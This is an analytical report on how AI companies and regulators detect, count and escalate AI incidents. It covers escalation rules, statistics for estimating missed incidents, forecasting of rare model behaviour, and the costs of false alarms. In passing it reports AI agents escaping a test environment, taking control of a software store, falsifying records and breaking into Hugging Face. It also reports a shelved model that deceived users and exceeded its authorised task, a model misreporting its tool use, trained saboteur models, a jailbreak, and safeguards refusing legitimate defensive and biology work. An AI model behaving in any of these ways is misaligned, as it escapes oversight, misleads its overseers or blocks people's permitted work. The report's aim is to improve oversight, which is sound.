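Anthropic's policy sorts models into *AI Safety Levels* (ASL), with stricter safeguards at higher levels. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic could not rule out, as it had for earlier models, that Claude Opus 4 could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards included filters to block help with such weapons and tighter protection of the model's weights. Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

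Uncertainty usually prevents action, as it does under a confirmed-harm rule, but in this case it led to more protection. The decision was probably easier because Anthropic already had the safeguards and could still sell the model. A company would find it harder to act on the same doubt if its only option were to withdraw a product.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having high biological capability without definitive proof that it had reached that level. This fits the statement in its framework that a one-time elicitation is "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". But the statement alone doesn't settle how to classify a model, because someone still has to decide how far below a warning level a score must be to be reassuring. A model that scores just below the level could have a true ability above it,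 and so, to some extent, could a model that scores far below it.

GPT-6 Astra's score on the biological weapons test described earlier was below OpenAI's warning level as marked, but above it when refusals and deliberately incomplete answers were counted as correct. A rule based on the recorded score would treat the model as below the warning level, but OpenAI could not rely on that score if a rule required the company to rule out the danger.

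A trigger of this kind is only as strict as the standard for ruling something out, and companies mostly set that standard themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18% and Anthropic scoring highest. A company that matched the best policy on each criterion would score 54%, so every company could raise its score by adopting commitments that at least one other company has already made.

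Three of the weaknesses are especially relevant to incomplete evidence:

- Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable meaning.
- Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified. A company can't rule out a danger that it hasn't thought to test for.
- Many kept important responses optional, for example by stating that they "may consider" a pause.

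The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company could behave better or worse than its policy. Low scores may also be normal in such a young field. But SB 53 gives large developers a new reason to keep their wording vague. A large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and a breach is easier to prove when the promise was precise.

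Companies also revise these frameworks, sometimes weakening commitments without a clear explanation. Anthropic has since begun to publish risk reports as well. But reviewers can judge a risk to be low without being able to rule it out, as METR's did in assessing the August report. Whether uncertainty leads to stronger safeguards therefore depends on whether a company's policy requires it to judge the risk low or to rule it out.

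### The stress test by Gomez and colleagues

Gomez and colleagues started with 27 possible considerations and reduced them to eight criteria, which their rule combines. Seven are the steps described earlier, from AI's causal role to near misses, and the eighth is whether irreversible harm in one country affects other countries. They left out intent because people can rarely determine it during a first assessment. The OpenAI case supports that choice, since the first explanation of the agents' motive had to change.

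They then worked through ten documented cases and asked whether the rule would have led to escalation, at which step, and on what evidence. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

| Case | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored espionage using Claude Code | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Sexualised images made with Grok | Escalate | Severity of the images as a group |
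| Chatbot users in mental distress | Escalate | Severity of the cases as a group |
| Russian-funded influence campaigns | Escalate | Shared pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| Russian-linked disinformation aimed at AI training data | Escalate | Shared pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| Exposed Moltbook database | Alert | Near miss |
| Agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Possible wider risk without severe harm |
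| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |

The rule worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a role, though applying it to them still took some judgement. The espionage case triggered immediate escalation, even though espionage isn't obviously one of the three listed events: help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen weights and loss of control.

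The Grok images and the chatbot users were harder to classify. Gomez and colleagues report that both cases qualified for escalation once they assessed many small harms together, but that neither reached level four, the minimum for escalation on severity, in any single category of harm. Both scored level three in several categories, and the rule has no way to combine these scores. These two of the five escalations therefore seem to depend on the researchers' judgement that the harm was severe overall. That judgement is reasonable, but another team following the written scale could have reached a different result.

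From the test and their reading of current laws, Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that lead to *under-detection*, meaning that serious cases don't trigger a response:

1. *Waiting for confirmed harm when the danger is visible earlier.* They think escalation before harm is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the event and its consequences.
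2. *Judging every incident alone.* SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident", and the law has no provision for adding incidents together.
3. *Using thresholds that people can't test in practice.* A developer can't easily tell from its own data whether it has breached a law on fundamental rights. California's numbers are clear but leave a gap, for example for a breach that causes psychological harm among 10,000 users.
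4. *Applying rules for single events to continuous harm*, such as distress among chatbot users.

Gomez and Machado suggest agreeing on measurable substitutes for untestable thresholds before an incident happens. For continuous harm, they propose borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI company would similarly track a harm over time and report an unusual rise. This requires regular data and common definitions, whereas OpenAI's estimate of users in distress was a single snapshot. If each company chose its own baseline, one with a high level of harm could treat that level as normal.

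The researchers also argue that better triggers are not enough. A trigger depends on definitions, and both depend on someone having the necessary data, so a rule against stealing model weights won't help if nobody notices the theft.

The study is better evidence of how such rules can fail than of how often they do. Gomez and colleagues chose the ten cases to cover different kinds of risk, and they tested a framework they had designed themselves. They acknowledge that ten cases can't represent every kind of risk and that other assessors might judge some steps differently. They don't report applying the EU and Californian rules to the same cases, so their criticism of those laws rests largely on the legal texts. The texts are strong evidence that the laws require confirmed harm, because their definitions include that condition.

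All ten cases in the test had also attracted attention already, but a company's security team mostly sees minor faults and false alerts. The test can't show how many of those the rule would escalate, so the rule could perform well on these ten cases and still be unusable in daily work.

### Applying the triggers to 5 July 2026

By 5 July, people at OpenAI had collectively seen agents exchange messages, reach the internet, scan the internal network and take administrator control of a shared software store. They knew of no victim outside the company, but six days later agents broke into Hugging Face.

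The *confirmed harm* would probably not have required a report under the AI Act's definition or SB 53, because nobody had been hurt and OpenAI repaired the store within days. It is less clear whether SB 53's deception category applied, because the agents had evaded controls in a test designed to measure hacking, not deception. Evidence that agents falsified records emerged only in August and concerned later activity. Even if OpenAI had decided on 5 July that the case qualified, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, the day the company learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

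The EU Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, might have led to an earlier report. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Counting from 5 July, that deadline fell on 10 July, one day before the break-in. But it isn't clear that the Code covers a breach of a developer's own systems during a test, and the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release. The Commission also could not impose penalties until 2 August 2026, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. A report to the Commission would not by itself have stopped the evaluations.

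An *event-type* rule could have applied much earlier. If OpenAI had required every case of an agent reaching the internet from a closed environment to be reported to the security leadership, the rule would have applied by 26 May, 46 days before the break-in. It would also have applied to harmless configuration mistakes, but telling a few senior people about those takes little effort.

The rule by Gomez and colleagues lists loss of developer control, which might describe the situation on 5 July. But the rule is meant for deciding whether countries need to coordinate, and OpenAI could still have dealt with the problem alone then by keeping its evaluations off. The same event can justify waking a company's head of security without justifying a call to a foreign government, so a list of events has to specify the response to each one.

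DORA's method of grouping would also have helped. The observations from May, June and July all involved the same software store, so they would have been in a single file, and the leaders who decided to restart would have seen the message board. This assumes that staff had recorded the earlier observations as incidents. A system that groups only recorded incidents might have left out the 27 June alert, because the on-call staff had advised that the run could continue.

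*Failure to rule out* bears most directly on the decision to restart on 7 July. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have needed evidence that the agents could not get out again. Its leaders might have thought they had that evidence, since responders had closed the route the agents used to gain control. If the rule required only that the known hole be closed, it would have allowed the restart. The evaluations would have stayed off if the rule also required an explanation of everything the agents had been doing with the store, because the leaders didn't know about the message board.

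## How to estimate what has not been found

A company that has found a few cases can't tell from any of these triggers how many more to expect. Statisticians have several methods for estimating this, and most take only a line of arithmetic. But each method relies on an assumption that often fails for AI incidents.

### Dividing by the detection rate

If a search finds 12 cases and these are 40% of all cases, the best estimate of the total is 12 / 0.4 = 30. The 40% is the search's *detection probability*, the chance that it finds any given case. This depends on how much the search covers and how often it recognises the cases there. A search that covers 80% of the places where cases could be and recognises half the cases there has a detection probability of 40%. The method assumes that all cases are about equally easy to find and that the 12 are real. Each false case among them adds 2.5 to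 the estimate.

Planting test cases measures the detection probability directly. If someone hides 20 invented incidents among the records and the searchers find 8, the estimated probability is 40%. With so few planted cases, the true probability could be anywhere from about 22% to 61% (a 90% confidence interval), so if the searchers also found 12 real incidents, the total could be anywhere from about 20 to 55. If they had found 80 of 200 planted cases instead, the total would probably be between 26 and 35.

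*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide to searching records of model behaviour, suggests using synthetic cases where real ones are rare. In its example, a simple search for words such as "sorry" found a few cases of models refusing a task but missed refusals that were worded differently.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs, but the auditor alone found only one. Three planted saboteurs give a very rough estimate of the detection rate, since a method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would catch all three about 5% of the time.

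The planted models also made no effort to hide, so the detection rate would probably be lower for a model that tried to. Planted cases only measure how well a search finds similar cases. A company should therefore plant mild and severe cases separately, since people may notice one kind far more often than the other.

### Correcting for late reports

Some cases are missing from this month's count only because nobody has reported them yet. If 25% of past reports arrived within a month of the incident, then 20 reports so far about this month's incidents suggest an eventual total of about 80.

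Abraham and colleagues apply this kind of correction to the AI Incident Database. Their fitted curve for self-driving cars implies that about 59% of reports arrive within 30 days, so 6 reports after a month would suggest about 10 in total. Deepfake reports need a much smaller correction, because their median delay since 2021 is one day.

The correction assumes that people report as quickly as they used to. If a public warning raises the share of reports arriving within a month from 25% to 50%, the same 20 reports imply a total of 40, not 80. The past share also has to come from months old enough for the slow reports to have arrived. If a month will eventually produce 40 reports and 10 of them arrive within a month, the correct share is 25%. Calculating it when only 20 have arrived gives 50%, which makes the corrections for later months too small.

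Correcting for reporting delays accounts for late reports but not for incidents that are never reported. If people report only 40% of incidents, and half of those reports arrive in the first month, 12 reports in that month imply 12 / (0.4 × 0.5) = 60 incidents. Nobody knows what share of AI incidents reaches public databases.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that even a database that overcounts some incidents is probably a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so much harm goes unreported. This is plausible for a total, but the bound holds only if unreported cases outnumber false ones, which may not be true for every type of incident.

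### Comparing two searches

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many fish in a later catch are marked. The same method works for incidents. Suppose a keyword search finds 20 incidents and a manual review finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The review found half of the keyword search's incidents, so it probably finds about half of all incidents, which would put the total at about 30. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the searches found 25 different incidents, so about 5 are still missing.

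Anthropic's July search found three incidents, and its later, wider scan found those three and one more. The formula gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, but this doesn't show that none are missing, because the formula always gives the larger count when one search finds everything the other did. The formula also requires the searches to be independent, and these weren't, because Anthropic knew of the fourth incident before it ran the second.

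Even if the searches were independent, an overlap of three would be weak evidence of how many incidents were missed. As with the three planted models, a scan that catches only 37% of incidents would find all three again about 5% of the time. At that rate, the four incidents it found would imply a total of about 11.

The estimate is too low when both searches miss the same kinds of incident. Suppose there are 100 incidents, and neither search can detect 50 of them. Each search finds 30 of the other 50, and 18 are on both lists. The formula gives 30 × 30 / 18 = 50, which is the number of detectable incidents and half the true total. Anthropic used Claude models for both searches, so both could miss a type of incident that Claude tends to misread.

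The estimated total can also be too high. If one search covers mainly hacking tests and another mainly training records, they will have few incidents in common, and the estimate is calculated by dividing by that small overlap.

### When a search finds nothing

All these methods scale up what investigators have found, so they don't work when investigators have found nothing. But finding nothing still limits how common an event is likely to be. If an event has probability *p* in each test, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

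Zero events in 10,000 tests are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 3 in 10,000. Over a billion uses, that could mean up to 300,000 events. Showing by testing alone that a billion uses would average fewer than one event would take about 3 billion tests with no events.

Medical researchers call this the *rule of three*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for studies with more than 30 participants, and adds that readers should ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects. The same question matters for AI. If the software that checks a model's answers detects only 40% of bad ones, the limit after 10,000 tests with no bad answers detected rises from 3 to 7.5 in 10,000. If the 10,000 tests are 100 scenarios with 100 near-identical versions of each, they may provide little more information than 100 tests, and the limit could be as high as 3 in 100.

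The rule gives an upper limit, not a best estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that when drug regulators use the rule, a side effect that never appeared in trials can look more common than it is. If none of the 300 people in a trial has the side effect, the limit is 1 in 100, even if the real rate is 1 in a million.

The rule also shows why it is hard to check a search by sampling the records it did not flag. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* recommends reviewing some of these records. Suppose a search leaves 99,000 records unflagged, and reviewers read 1,000 of them at random without finding an incident. The unflagged records could still contain about 300 incidents. Sampling works well for common behaviour, but planted cases are more informative for rare incidents.

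### Forecasts of rare behaviour

A test normally records only whether a model misbehaved. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how likely the model is to misbehave for each question, even if it never does so in the test. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might answer the same request once in 10,000 tries.

Their method has four steps:

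1. Take a sample of requests, such as 1,000.
2. Estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each one, by asking many times or by using the probabilities the model assigns to its possible words.
3. Fit a line to the ten highest probabilities, which shows how the worst request gets worse as the sample grows.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release.

In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 requests has a 10^−6 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10^−4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and in the pattern that Jones and colleagues found, it shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in requests. The riskiest of 10,000 requests would then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A test with 1,000 requests would probably show no failures, but someone who kept repeating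 the riskiest of 100,000 would soon get a harmful answer.

The researchers tested this method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true risk. Across a wider range of sample sizes and models, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

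A factor of 10 is a wide margin, because a forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%. In most experiments, Jones and colleagues also measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which misses responses that give the same information in other words. They assumed that requests after release resemble those in the test, but real attackers change their approach when it fails. Their simulated deployments had at most a few hundred thousand requests, while companies' models answer billions a day.

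OpenAI has since compared forecasts made with a different method against what happened after release. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted how often it showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the newer model's release, they measured the same misbehaviours in its real conversations. Most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the actual rate.

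The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error for that model would have been about 2.5-fold.

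Their method didn't clearly beat the simplest forecast, which is that each rate stays the same as for the previous model. It was better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least half, it was better for 8. So it seems most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast.

The results are strongest for fairly common misbehaviour. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but would happen about 100 times in a billion. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and then correcting for the bias this introduces.

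*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a related method: it steers the model towards harmful answers, then adjusts the count to correct for the steering. If steering made a harmful answer 1,000 times as likely, 50 harmful answers in 10,000 steered runs would imply a normal rate of about 5 in a million. Without steering, it would take about 200,000 runs to see one harmful answer. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites seven other papers from 2026 on rare behaviour in language models, so these methods may improve quickly. But the forecasts OpenAI checked against real use were for behaviour common enough to count, and a forecast for a one-in-a-billion failure is still an extrapolation.

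### Extending a score curve

Testers can extrapolate a capability score in a similar way if it is still rising when the test ends. In AISI's example, the model's success rate was 30% with 50 million tokens, and each doubling of the token budget had added about 5.4 percentage points. If that trend continued, the model would reach about 41% with 200 million tokens and 53% with a billion.

Extending the curve to larger token budgets assumes that it keeps its shape, but it may flatten, or a better way of using the tokens may raise it. Testers can partly check this by fitting the curve only to the smaller budgets and seeing whether it predicts the score at the largest one. If the score is zero at every budget, there is no slope to extend, so the best they can do is count how many steps of a task the model completes.

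No single correction factor works for all of these cases. The roughly sevenfold gain that AISI measured on long hacking tasks would be far too large for medical questions or for Anthropic's count of incidents. The right factor depends on how people tested or searched, how hard the capability or incident is to detect, and what the number measures, so a company should measure the factor for its own tests and searches rather than use one from a well-known case.

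### Best estimates and reasonable worst cases

A *reasonable worst case* is a value that the truth is unlikely to exceed, such as a 95% upper limit. It is much less extreme than the worst case anyone can imagine. If a search finds 12 cases and is known to detect each case with a probability of 40%, the best estimate of the total is 30 and the reasonable worst case is 44. If there were more than 44 cases, the chance of finding 12 or fewer would be below 5%.

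The gap between the best estimate and the upper limit can be much wider. Suppose a new model passes all 10,000 of its tests, and earlier models failed about once in a million uses. A sensible best estimate for a billion uses might be 1,000 failures, while the upper limit from the tests alone is 300,000. A company could start from 1,000 when planning how many people to hire to handle complaints, but it shouldn't ignore the higher figure when deciding whether the model may control something dangerous.

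Multiplying several worst cases exaggerates the danger. Suppose an estimate needs three corrections, each with a best estimate of 2 and a 5% chance of being above 4. The best overall estimate is 8 times the first finding. Multiplying the three worst cases gives 64, but if the corrections are independent, the chance that all three are above 4 is 1 in 8,000. If their errors also follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor has a 5% chance of exceeding about 27.

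These limits account for chance but not for a wrong assumption. In the example with shared blind spots, the standard 95% upper limit is about 58 incidents, but the true number is 100. Asking which assumption would cause the largest error if it were false is often more useful than calculating the limit more precisely.

### Whether danger could rise in a jump

Scaling up early evidence works only if the danger grows fairly regularly. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares Jones and colleagues' method to predicting how cold a lake is at depth from measurements near the surface. Such forecasts can fail if the trend changes abruptly. Many lakes, for example, have a layer where the temperature drops sharply within a few metres, and nobody could predict that drop from measurements in the warm water above.

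Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* opposes building superintelligent AI, argue in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025) that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. If they are right, small incidents are weak evidence of the size of a later disaster, and no correction factor would help.

Some apparent jumps in capability come from measuring only the final result. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like AISI's simulated network, and a model has the same chance of success at each one. As that chance rises from 70% to 90% and then 98%, the chance of completing the whole attack rises from about 1 in 90,000 to 3% and then 52%. Testers who measure the individual steps can see steady progress that would look like a sudden danger if they counted only completed attacks. But measuring steps helps only if testers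 know which ones matter and the model doesn't hide its ability. Yudkowsky and Soares are most worried about an AI that wouldn't make its attempt until it could succeed.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't rule out warnings, but they doubt that any will be clear. In their view, an AI capable of killing everyone wouldn't make a clumsy mistake first. Any earlier disaster would therefore come from a much weaker system, and people could draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue that they needed to build better AI faster for defence. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to get used to each small step. By August 2025, they wrote, models had tried to escape from test environments in laboratory experiments, and most of the world had paid little attention.

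Events in the summer of 2026 partly contradict this, because the break-in at Hugging Face prompted OpenAI and Anthropic to act. But their responses mostly concerned how they test and monitor their models. The incidents didn't lead companies to stop developing more advanced AI, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares want.

The absence of a clear warning is more reassuring when a real danger would be more likely to produce one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of a severe danger. If such a danger would produce a clear warning half the time, seeing none lowers that estimate to about 5%. If it would produce one only a tenth of the time, the estimate falls to about 9%.

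The reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that ambiguous warnings are still useful to people who have prepared for them. Today's models are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so a model might try something harmful before it can succeed. If an ambiguous event is three times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, seeing one raises the probability that the danger is real from 10% to 25%, and a second, independent event of the same kind raises it to 50%. A company that has decided in advance what to do at 25% can act on the first event, while one that waits for proof may explain away each event separately.

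Yudkowsky and Soares write that warnings will help far more if people start preparing now. They compare AI companies unfavourably with NASA, whose engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to learn from the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. But they oppose waiting for a warning before taking any action. If the first sign of a danger is the disaster itself, preparing to interpret warnings won't prevent it, and the case for acting earlier has to rest on arguments about how AI systems would behave rather than on counts of past incidents.

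## What correcting too far costs, and how a rule can limit it

A company that plans to act once the chance of danger reaches 25% needs a reason for choosing that figure. A *false alarm* is an escalation for a case that turns out not to be severe. The right figure depends on how much loss a false alarm causes and how much loss early action prevents when the case is severe.

### The break-even threshold

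Let *p* be the chance that a case is severe, *C* the cost of a false alarm, and *B* the loss that early action averts in a severe case, after subtracting the cost of the response. Over many similar cases, early escalation saves an average of *p* × *B* per case and wastes (1 − *p*) × *C*. It is worthwhile when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If *B* is 20 times *C*, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. Responding early then makes sense if one case in ten is severe, but not if one in fifty is.

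The threshold rises when the response is burdensome. If *B* stays at 20 and *C* rises from 1 to 10, the threshold is 33%. It also rises when the response does little good, so a *C* of 1 and a *B* of 2 also give 33%. *B* counts only the harm that early action would prevent and a later response would not. *B* can be small even for a terrible event, because the damage is already done or an attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

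A very large *B* pushes the threshold towards zero. If a disaster would do a million times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating is a chance of about one in a million. Nobody can estimate such a small chance from early evidence, so anyone following a rule based on that *B* would escalate almost everything. People who argue from a very large *B* also tend to treat *C* as a nuisance, but a mistaken response can itself leave people less safe.

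### Why rare cases produce many false alarms

Suppose a company receives 1,000 warning signals, of which 10 come from severe cases. A narrow trigger catches 90% of the severe cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, while a wide trigger catches 99% but wrongly flags 30%.

| | Narrow trigger | Wide trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases caught | 9 | 9.9 |
| False alarms | 99 | 297 |
| All alarms | 108 | About 307 |
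| Share of alarms that are right | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Net benefit if *C* is 1 and *B* is 20 | 81 | −99 |

Even the narrow trigger is right only 8.3% of the times it fires, but it is still worth having because that is above the 5% threshold. The wide trigger does more harm than good. It catches about one additional severe case but raises 198 more false alarms, which would be worthwhile only if *B* were more than 220 times *C*.

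Someone who looks only at missed cases would prefer the wide trigger. After a disaster, investigators usually ask why nobody acted on a signal, and they are much less likely to examine the hundreds of similar signals that were false alarms.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has much stronger safeguards. Only selected organisations could use Mythos 5, for defensive security work. On 12 June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both.

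The order came after researchers at Amazon found a *jailbreak* in Fable 5 and told Anthropic. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that a model does something its safeguards should block. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the discovery to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. On 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. An official letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and both models were offline by about 10 pm.

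The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, wherever they lived. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The order also covered the company's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026) warns that such restrictions can shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The government's reasons come mainly from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and from unnamed officials. Sacks said that the jailbreak got past the barrier between the consumer product and the hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware reports that he also said the government issued the order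 reluctantly and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. A source told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and had dismissed the finding as isolated. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, adds the legal argument that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology.

The officials' worry was a reasonable response to early evidence. Amazon had found a bypass within about two days of the release, so others might soon find worse ones, and nobody can take back what an attacker has already learned from a model.

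The main objection is that withdrawing the models prevented very little. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could use another model, and *B* was close to zero.

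Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's findings, thought the order would hurt defenders. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but repaired the same code when asked to. Moussouris argued that defenders need exactly this kind of help. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order.

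Anthropic had an obvious interest in these conclusions, and it chose Moussouris as a reviewer. But its central claim was that other models could do the same thing, and running Amazon's requests on a few of them would have tested that quickly. Company officials made this claim to the government on 12 June. On the published evidence, the withdrawal looks like a false alarm about this jailbreak. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5 had behaved recklessly in tests, but that doesn't change this conclusion because it concerns a different danger.

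The case is also an imperfect example of correcting too far, because the jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Herrera and Nolan also cite a report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, more than 100 according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal. By then Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Moussouris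 had predicted that any attempted fix would make the model less useful for defence.

The effects also reached other companies. According to DW, the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

### Safeguards that get in defenders' way

Two weeks after Fable 5 returned, Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The models' safeguards blocked its first attempts because they couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker planning one. The newsletter attacksurfaceai identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

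Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own servers. The company still finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending the stolen credentials in its records outside the company. The block therefore did Hugging Face little harm, but a smaller company without its own servers or AI specialists could have lost days while attackers were still inside. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards, and advised other companies to have a suitable model ready before an attack.

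OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access through its programme for trusted security workers. This is a sensible remedy, but the newsletter points out that access after an attack is a poor substitute for having it beforehand.

Biologists face a longer-lasting version of the same problem. Anthropic has said that Fable 5 passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, so researchers can't yet use it for professional biology or drug development. Each redirected request seems a smaller false alarm than the June withdrawal, but together they could do more harm by holding back research.

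Automatic safeguards can also interrupt unrelated work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse. When this happens in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the flagged action, but for a developer using the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. The same mistake is much more disruptive in the middle of a long task that nobody is watching.

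### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised task and one about reporting what it had done.

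OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November. If GPT-6.2 replaced the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, users waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released Astra. OpenAI also lost some of the money and work it had put into Astra. But no customer had built anything on Astra, so shelving it caused far less disruption than withdrawing Fable 5 did. The same evidence can therefore be enough to justify holding back a new model but not recalling one that people already use.

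Outsiders can't tell whether shelving the model prevented any harm. If it would have behaved well in ordinary use, the decision was a false alarm that no one will discover. Cases like this make cautious rules look better than they are, because people can't distinguish needless delays from those that prevented a disaster.

### Do people learn to ignore alarms?

People who receive many false alarms may stop responding to real ones. *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports a laboratory experiment in which about 90% of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. If security staff did the same with the narrow trigger, they would respond to 8.3% of its alarms and catch fewer than one of the nine severe cases it flagged. Trained staff who can look into an alarm before deciding should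 do much better.

Many workplaces have alarms this unreliable. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms from intensive care units at one hospital and found that 88.8% were false, close to the narrow trigger's 91.7%. The hospital figure shows how much needless noise staff put up with, but not how many patients it harmed.

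Research on tornado warnings addresses harm more directly, but its results conflict. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much places typically differ) in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

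*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no such effect. A county's actual share of false warnings didn't predict whether residents took protective action. Residents had little idea what that share was, and thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

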